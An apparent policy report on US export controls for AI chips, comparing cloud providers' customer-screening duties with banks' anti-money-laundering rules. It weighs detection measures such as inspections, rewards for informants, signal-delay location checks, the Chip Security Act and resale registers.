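The present duties of American banks developed over almost 50 years. A 1970 law made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. Some customers then split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime in 1986. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required banks to verify the identity of new customers and barred them from holding accounts for foreign "shell banks", which have no physical presence anywhere. Banks did not have to identify the people behind most corporate customers until 2018. They must now identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it.

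Heavy penalties, like those against BNP Paribas and ABN Amro, gave banks a reason to take these duties seriously. Even banks that were never fined had to pay for compliance. The Government Accountability Office examined eleven banks in 2020 and found that they had spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of their 2018 operating expenses on complying with anti-money-laundering law. The smallest banks spent about 2%, and the three largest spent less than 1% each. More than half of the money went to checking customers and filing reports. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up one by one.

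Investigating customers should be cheaper for cloud providers than for banks. A bank may have millions of customers, but a cloud customer matters under the chip rule only if it uses about 95 servers or more, alone or together with other Chinese customers. A provider that spent $20,000 investigating each of 50 customers of that size would spend $1 million, less than 4% of the price of the hardware that one of them would use. But the provider must also group its smaller Chinese customers together, and many companies that rent out AI chips are only a few years old and have no compliance department.

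### What a data centre can know, and what it can lose

| | Banks | Cloud providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers and owners | Owners of 25% or more, and one controlling person | Headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Records of use | Payer, payee and amount of each payment | Who connected, when, from where and to how many chips |
| What the United States can take away | Access to dollars, or a US banking licence | Future supplies of chips |
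| Foreign subsidiaries | Duties often vary with the host country | The control follows the chip everywhere |
| Shell customers | Shell banks banned, shell companies allowed after checks | No ban, but a duty to investigate ownership |

Chinese ownership is easy to identify in openly owned subsidiaries, such as ByteDance's in Singapore, but harder when there is no parent company. A start-up founded by Chinese engineers and headquartered in Singapore may fall outside the licence requirement even if all its money comes from investors in China. BIS tells data centres to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but under the rule the need for a licence depends on headquarters.

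The Treasury's sanctions rule is broader in one respect, because OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own half of it. BIS adopted a similar test for the Entity List in September 2025, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Adopts Long-Awaited "Affiliate Rule"* (2025), but suspended it for a year in November (BIS, 2025).

Usage records are more promising. Before the rule, Morrison Foerster advised companies to keep logs of who used the hardware, when and from where, and to include contract terms that let an operator audit a customer or cut it off. But a customer can hide its location behind a relay in another country, and logs only help if somebody acts on them. Standard Chartered's staff knew that clients were connecting from Iran long before the bank blocked them.

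An operator can also learn little from the logs about the purpose of the work, which matters for the recommender exemption. ByteDance needs to train recommender systems for its video apps, and the same cluster can also train a language model. Both jobs keep thousands of chips busy for days. An operator that does not inspect its customer's software will mostly have to trust the customer to say which one is running.

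Operators do have something to lose, because they depend on new chips much as a European bank depends on dollars, and the lenders who finance their buildings depend on those chips arriving. Malaysia reacted quickly for the same reason. Two days after the rule appeared, its government said data centres must comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Within another week, CNA also reported, it was advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed.

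Cloud operators, however, have a stronger incentive than banks to overlook possible violations. BNP Paribas could have dropped its Sudanese clients and remained a huge bank, whereas Nscale would have lost almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue without ByteDance. An operator in that position may choose to risk its future chip supply rather than lose most of its income now, especially if it doubts that BIS will find out.

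The chip rule largely avoids the kind of rerouting seen at German banks' foreign affiliates, because moving a Chinese customer from a data centre in Malaysia to one in Norway does not change how the end-use control applies. Enforcement is limited because BIS can check an operator in Norway or Japan only with the cooperation of the operator or its government.

Shell customers are as much of a problem for cloud operators as for banks. In the Malaysian case, a renter formed a local company when a Singaporean one drew attention. A careful operator would ask why a new company with no product needs 300 AI servers and where its money comes from. The operator's bank can help answer the second question, because it sees whether the tenant or an unrelated party in Hong Kong pays the rent. Morrison Foerster lists mismatched payers and newly formed companies making large payments as warning signs for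 banks.

### Where the comparison fails

Banks had years to improve because the conduct they had to stop went on for years, so closing an account in the third year still prevented the fourth year's payments. But a company that wants to train a model may need a data centre for only a few weeks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. Judged by TPP alone, the 2,000 B200s in Norway could do that much work in about 26 days, so the 90 days that BIS has given existing data centres would be enough for three such runs. A customer that stayed just below the threshold, with 757 H100s, would need about five months for one run. These estimates exclude failed runs and earlier experiments, and leading models now take far more computing than V3 did.

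A trained model is also much easier to remove than money. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, so the customer could copy them out over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about 90 minutes. A bank can freeze a suspect's deposit, but a cloud operator that learns the truth about a customer a month later can't take back a model that has already been copied.

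Speed is less of an advantage for a company that wants to offer its model to the public, because serving millions of users takes chips every day. Models also go out of date within months, so a developer keeps needing more computing. Cutting off a customer late can therefore still slow its next model, even though it has already built the first.

Cloud computing also has no central point like New York, where US regulators can compare dollar payments across banks. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 chips, over nine times the threshold, while each operator saw a customer below it. Bank customers once split cash deposits in the same way to stay under a limit.

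Splitting the training of a large model across distant sites slows it down, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between sites are slower. That slowdown is shrinking. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that large AI companies are already linking clusters in different regions because single sites run short of power and cooling. The rule adds sites together when their operators link them, but if a customer links them, the operators may not know. Work that needs little communication between chips, such as running a finished model or trying out many small ones, runs almost as well on ten separate clusters as on one.

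### Industry's objections

Lawyers and operators complain most about uncertainty. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points to contest, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate. The firm also calls "contestable" some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies in the past. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would reasonably object if BIS now treated that business as unlawful. That treatment would also make operators less willing to disclose their past customers when they apply for a licence.

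The objection about investment is strongest in Malaysia, which attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI are at risk. Singapore is also studying the rule and says it is looking for ways to keep trusted access to chips for legitimate businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In the same article, Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects it to become progressively harder for companies to work with both American and Chinese technology, until they have to choose.

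These losses are real, but the rule was partly meant to cause them. A data centre whose business plan depended on renting restricted chips to Chinese companies was selling what the export ban was meant to withhold. Operators with few Chinese customers have a stronger complaint, because they still need a licence for every shipment while their American competitors in the same city need only file reports.

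South Korea's chip industry also objects to the rule because it narrows the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a foreign designer's chip does not need a licence. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies ordering chips through paper companies in third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports fears that Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms will lose orders from legitimate designers in the five countries. A chip factory might turn away a small Malaysian designer because its orders would rarely be worth a long investigation, much as banks refused relief payments.

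## How can the chance of detection be raised?

Customer checks and licence conditions deter buyers only if someone is likely to notice violations. The main proposals for improving detection are more inspectors, rewards for informants, location checks on the chips themselves, and registers that record each resale. They differ in how early they catch a diversion, which matters because officials have a chance to seize servers in a Malaysian warehouse but not once they reach Shenzhen.

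### More inspectors

BIS's enforcement arm is growing from a small base. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that funded enforcement positions rose from 171 in fiscal 2013 to 247 in 2024. BIS's end-use checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

The table draws on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) and testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

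| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2026 | 2027, requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officers posted abroad | 12 (in mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

BIS requested $303 million for all its work in 2026, but Congress provided $235 million in *Public Law 119–74* (2026).

The best argument for hiring more agents is their caseload. In 2025 a BIS field agent handled about 23 cases on average, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10. BIS admitted that its agents could not address many potential violations. More agents would therefore make it more likely that a diversion the government already suspects leads to a charge.

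Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the cost of 290 new agents and about 40 more officers abroad at $151.9 million, or roughly $460,000 per position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS calculates that each agent has generated over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, but a few very large cases raise that average. In fiscal 2024, its civil penalties and criminal fines totaled about $11.5 million, or less than $80,000 for each of its roughly 150 investigators.

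Fines are also a poor measure of success against smugglers. Breaking up a ring that works through a shell company with no assets brings in almost nothing, while a settlement with a company like Applied Materials brings in hundreds of millions of dollars. If Congress judged BIS by the fines it collects, the bureau would have good reason to neglect professional evaders.

### Better inspections

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery, about one in 14,600. That ratio overstates the problem, because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to pick the riskiest. But BIS falls short in both selection and follow-up.

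According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and with spreadsheets. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's guide to choosing targets. One specialist looked at shipments from the past year, and another went back five years.

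The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong were still open in BIS's records. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, specialists had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of all this from the auditors, partly because the computer system could not send reminders. The same office's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020) had already criticised the monitoring of these checks. Better software and supervision could make existing inspections more useful at little cost.

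Of 676 inspections related to Russia and Belarus, 38 found signs of a breach and officers could not complete another 94, which is often a warning sign. BIS chose these targets because they looked risky, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary customers. Some of the 544 favourable ratings may also have been obtained by deception, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

Officials usually notify the foreign government or the company before an inspection, which gives a dishonest customer time to prepare. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes ways to make inspections harder to stage. Inspectors would check the identity of everyone who meets them against a list submitted in advance, test whether the machines work, and look for tampered labels. They would also need a reliable list of the serial numbers that should be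 on site.

Another proposal is to ask a customer, at short notice, to send back chips chosen at random. A replica would fail this test. If a customer had diverted half its chips and was asked for ten, the chance that it still had all ten would be about one in a thousand. Honest customers would temporarily lose the use of the chips they returned, and nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

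Video inspections are cheaper than site visits, but a customer could fake the footage with AI. Private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out more visits without more government staff, though no accreditation system exists. BIS would have to choose the auditors or supervise them closely, since Super Micro's compliance checks allegedly involved a "friendly" auditor.

### Rewards for informants

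Smuggling servers involves people who can see that something is wrong, such as a warehouse worker who changes labels or an accountant who books the payments. They may know about a shipment before it leaves, even when the paperwork looks legitimate.

The Treasury already runs a whistleblower programme for sanctions and money-laundering violations. It pays 10% to 30% of the penalty when the penalty exceeds $1 million, and can add an award for a related export-control case. BIS can also use its budget to pay informers under the export-control statute, but it does not promise them a fixed share, which would persuade someone to risk their job.

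The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would make that promise. Informants who provide original information would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Employees could sue over retaliation and win back their jobs and lost pay. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, as announced in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). House leaders then held it without sending it to a committee, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

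The closest model is the whistleblower programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission has run since 2011, with the same range of awards. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had paid more than $2 billion to several hundred people, so rewards do bring in information that leads to large penalties. How much fraud the programme deterred cannot be determined from these results. Tips also create a lot of work. The commission received about 25,000 in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 individuals. BIS agents already had 19 unexamined or developing leads each on top of their cases, so a reward programme without more staff would mostly add to the backlog.

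A reward based on fines is also weakest against shell companies. If a solvent company unlawfully sells $10 million of servers and pays the maximum fine of $20 million, an informant who gets 10% to 30% of the fine would receive $2 million to $6 million. If a shell company unlawfully sells $1 million of servers and has assets worth 5% of that, the government can collect only $50,000, and the informant would get at most $15,000. Congress could fix this by also counting the hardware and cash that officials seize. In the Hao Global case, where officials seized $50 million, the same percentages would yield $5 million to $15 million.

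Smugglers can protect themselves from informants by employing few people, relying on relatives or moving the repacking abroad. A right to sue in an American court is of little use to a warehouse worker in Johor. A large reward still makes it risky to bring in any new accomplice, including the brokers and freight agents a big scheme needs.

### How a chip can show where it is

GPS is unsuitable for locating AI chips because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely on the time a message takes to travel instead:

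1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Johor receives a chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

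A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a diverted chip cannot appear closer to the landmark than it is. A busy network can make a lawful chip seem too far away, but the server can reduce these false alarms by repeating the test and using the fastest reply.

The method identifies only a region. That is precise enough for Malaysia or Singapore but less useful for Vietnam, whose capital is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. Landmarks on several sides of a data centre would narrow the area.

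Location verification would cost little compared with the trade. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank that also published Avellar and Grunewald's paper, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, which would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than the price of 45 servers in one of the Earthmade orders.

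Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own optional monitoring software, which can estimate a chip's location. Honest customers can install it to help show where their chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

### What location checks miss

A chip replies only when it is switched on and connected, so a landmark gets no reply from a diverted server that is off or offline, just as it gets none from a server still in its box. US officials have reportedly filled part of this gap by hiding trackers in suspicious shipments (SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025)), but a smuggler who repacks the servers may find them.

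A buyer in China could also keep its chips permanently offline, so regulators would have to treat a long period offline as a reason to inspect. If officials had applied a 60-day limit to Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, its idle servers would have attracted attention early, whatever an auditor saw in the warehouse. The limit would also flag builders whose data centres were running late, so someone would still have to visit.

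The most serious technical weakness is the secret key. A smuggler who extracted it could use a computer near the landmark to reply for a chip in China. Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult, and the smuggler would have to do it for each chip unless they found a flaw shared by every chip of that model.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that these checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining them with physical inspections. This seems right, because a remote server can check thousands of chips a day, and an inspector can open the box of any chip that does not respond.

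### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require that advanced chips sold abroad have a security mechanism that can reveal unlawful diversion. The original bill allowed 180 days. Neither version requires signal-delay checks, since the Secretary could accept other methods, including on-site audits. The original bill would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

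The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures in that bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced. The Commerce Department could add that requirement in its rules without a change to the bill.

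In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment, but the H100 demonstration supports Foster's account.

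### Privacy and security objections

Nvidia worries most that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. Chinese officials have questioned whether the chips contain hidden controls, and the company has replied that they have no kill switches or backdoors. A location check requires neither, and it reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but nothing about the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch. Customers may still fear that a government able to demand a location check today will demand something more intrusive later, and no technical design can fully remove that fear.

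Location checks also pose security risks. Some military and financial data centres keep their machines off the internet, and connecting them for a check would give hackers a new way in. The bill's option of on-site audits suits these customers. A central record of where every advanced chip is would be valuable to spies and competitors. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, which would at least keep chip makers from seeing one another's customers.

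Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that location checks cannot police remote access because they cannot show whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### Registers of chips and resales

Inspectors and landmark servers can reveal that a chip is missing only if there is a record of where it should be, and US officials lack a complete one. Export filings list what a company shipped, but not what a foreign buyer still has a year later. The general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs, but BIS already requires these logs, and reports twice a year, from foreign data centres it has approved in advance to receive chips.

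Nvidia sells some chips directly to data centres and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many smaller resellers. A register would follow the chip through each of these sales:

| Company | What it would record |
| --- | --- |
| Chip maker | The chip's serial number and first buyer |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it |
| Distributor or reseller | Each resale, before delivery |
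| Data centre | Arrival, current stock, and any sale or scrapping |

The register would show BIS whom to ask first if a reseller's buyer never confirmed delivery. It would also make it harder for sellers who don't ask questions to claim that they had no reason for doubt.

Most of the information is already in companies' sales systems, so the main work would be to standardise it, protect it and persuade foreign resellers to report. BIS could make reporting a condition of the licences that suppliers now need for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. There is some precedent. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required certain large data-centre operators to verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country.

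A register that relies only on paper is easy to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge them, and printed serial numbers are no better if people can peel off the labels. Tying each entry to the secret key inside the chip would make a false entry much harder to sustain. A buyer who claimed to have 500 servers would have to send the landmark 4,000 correctly signed replies, one from each chip.

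CSET recommends making one body responsible for tracking each chip's intended location, even after several resales. If each reseller reported only on its own customers, the shell company at the end of the chain would have to report its own crime.

### Catching more shell companies or fining them more

The shell company in the earlier example buys $1 million of servers, expects a $500,000 profit and has $50,000 in assets. The table shows its average gain from one shipment under different policies, using the deterrence condition's assumption that a company loses its profit when officials catch it.

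| Policy | Chance of being caught | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present fine | 10% | $445,000 |
| Maximum fine ten times higher | 10% | $445,000 |
| More detection, after delivery | 50% | $225,000 |
| More detection, with the servers seized on the way | 50% | –$275,000 |

The larger fine again makes no difference. Catching five times as many shipments halves the gain from smuggling, but it remains profitable unless officials find the servers in time to seize them. This favours informants and inspections before delivery over location checks, which usually detect diversion after a chip should have been switched on.

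A solvent seller would respond to either policy. With the same profit and a 10% chance of paying a $2 million fine, it gains $250,000 on average. Doubling the fine reduces the gain to $50,000, and doubling the chance of being caught reduces it to zero.

Detecting diversion after delivery can still hurt a shell company that depends on repeat orders. Suppose the company plans ten $1 million purchases from the same server maker and expects a $500,000 profit on each. If a location check after each delivery has a 50% chance of exposing the diversion and ending the sales, the company will complete about two purchases on average. Its expected profit falls from $5 million to about $1 million, even if nobody pays a fine or goes to prison.

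The organisers could then set up another company and start again. The seller can make this less worthwhile by keeping a new customer's first order small and shipping more only after a location check shows that the first chips are in the right place. Under this rule, a smuggler who wanted $100 million of servers would first have to run a genuine data centre or create many convincing fake customers.
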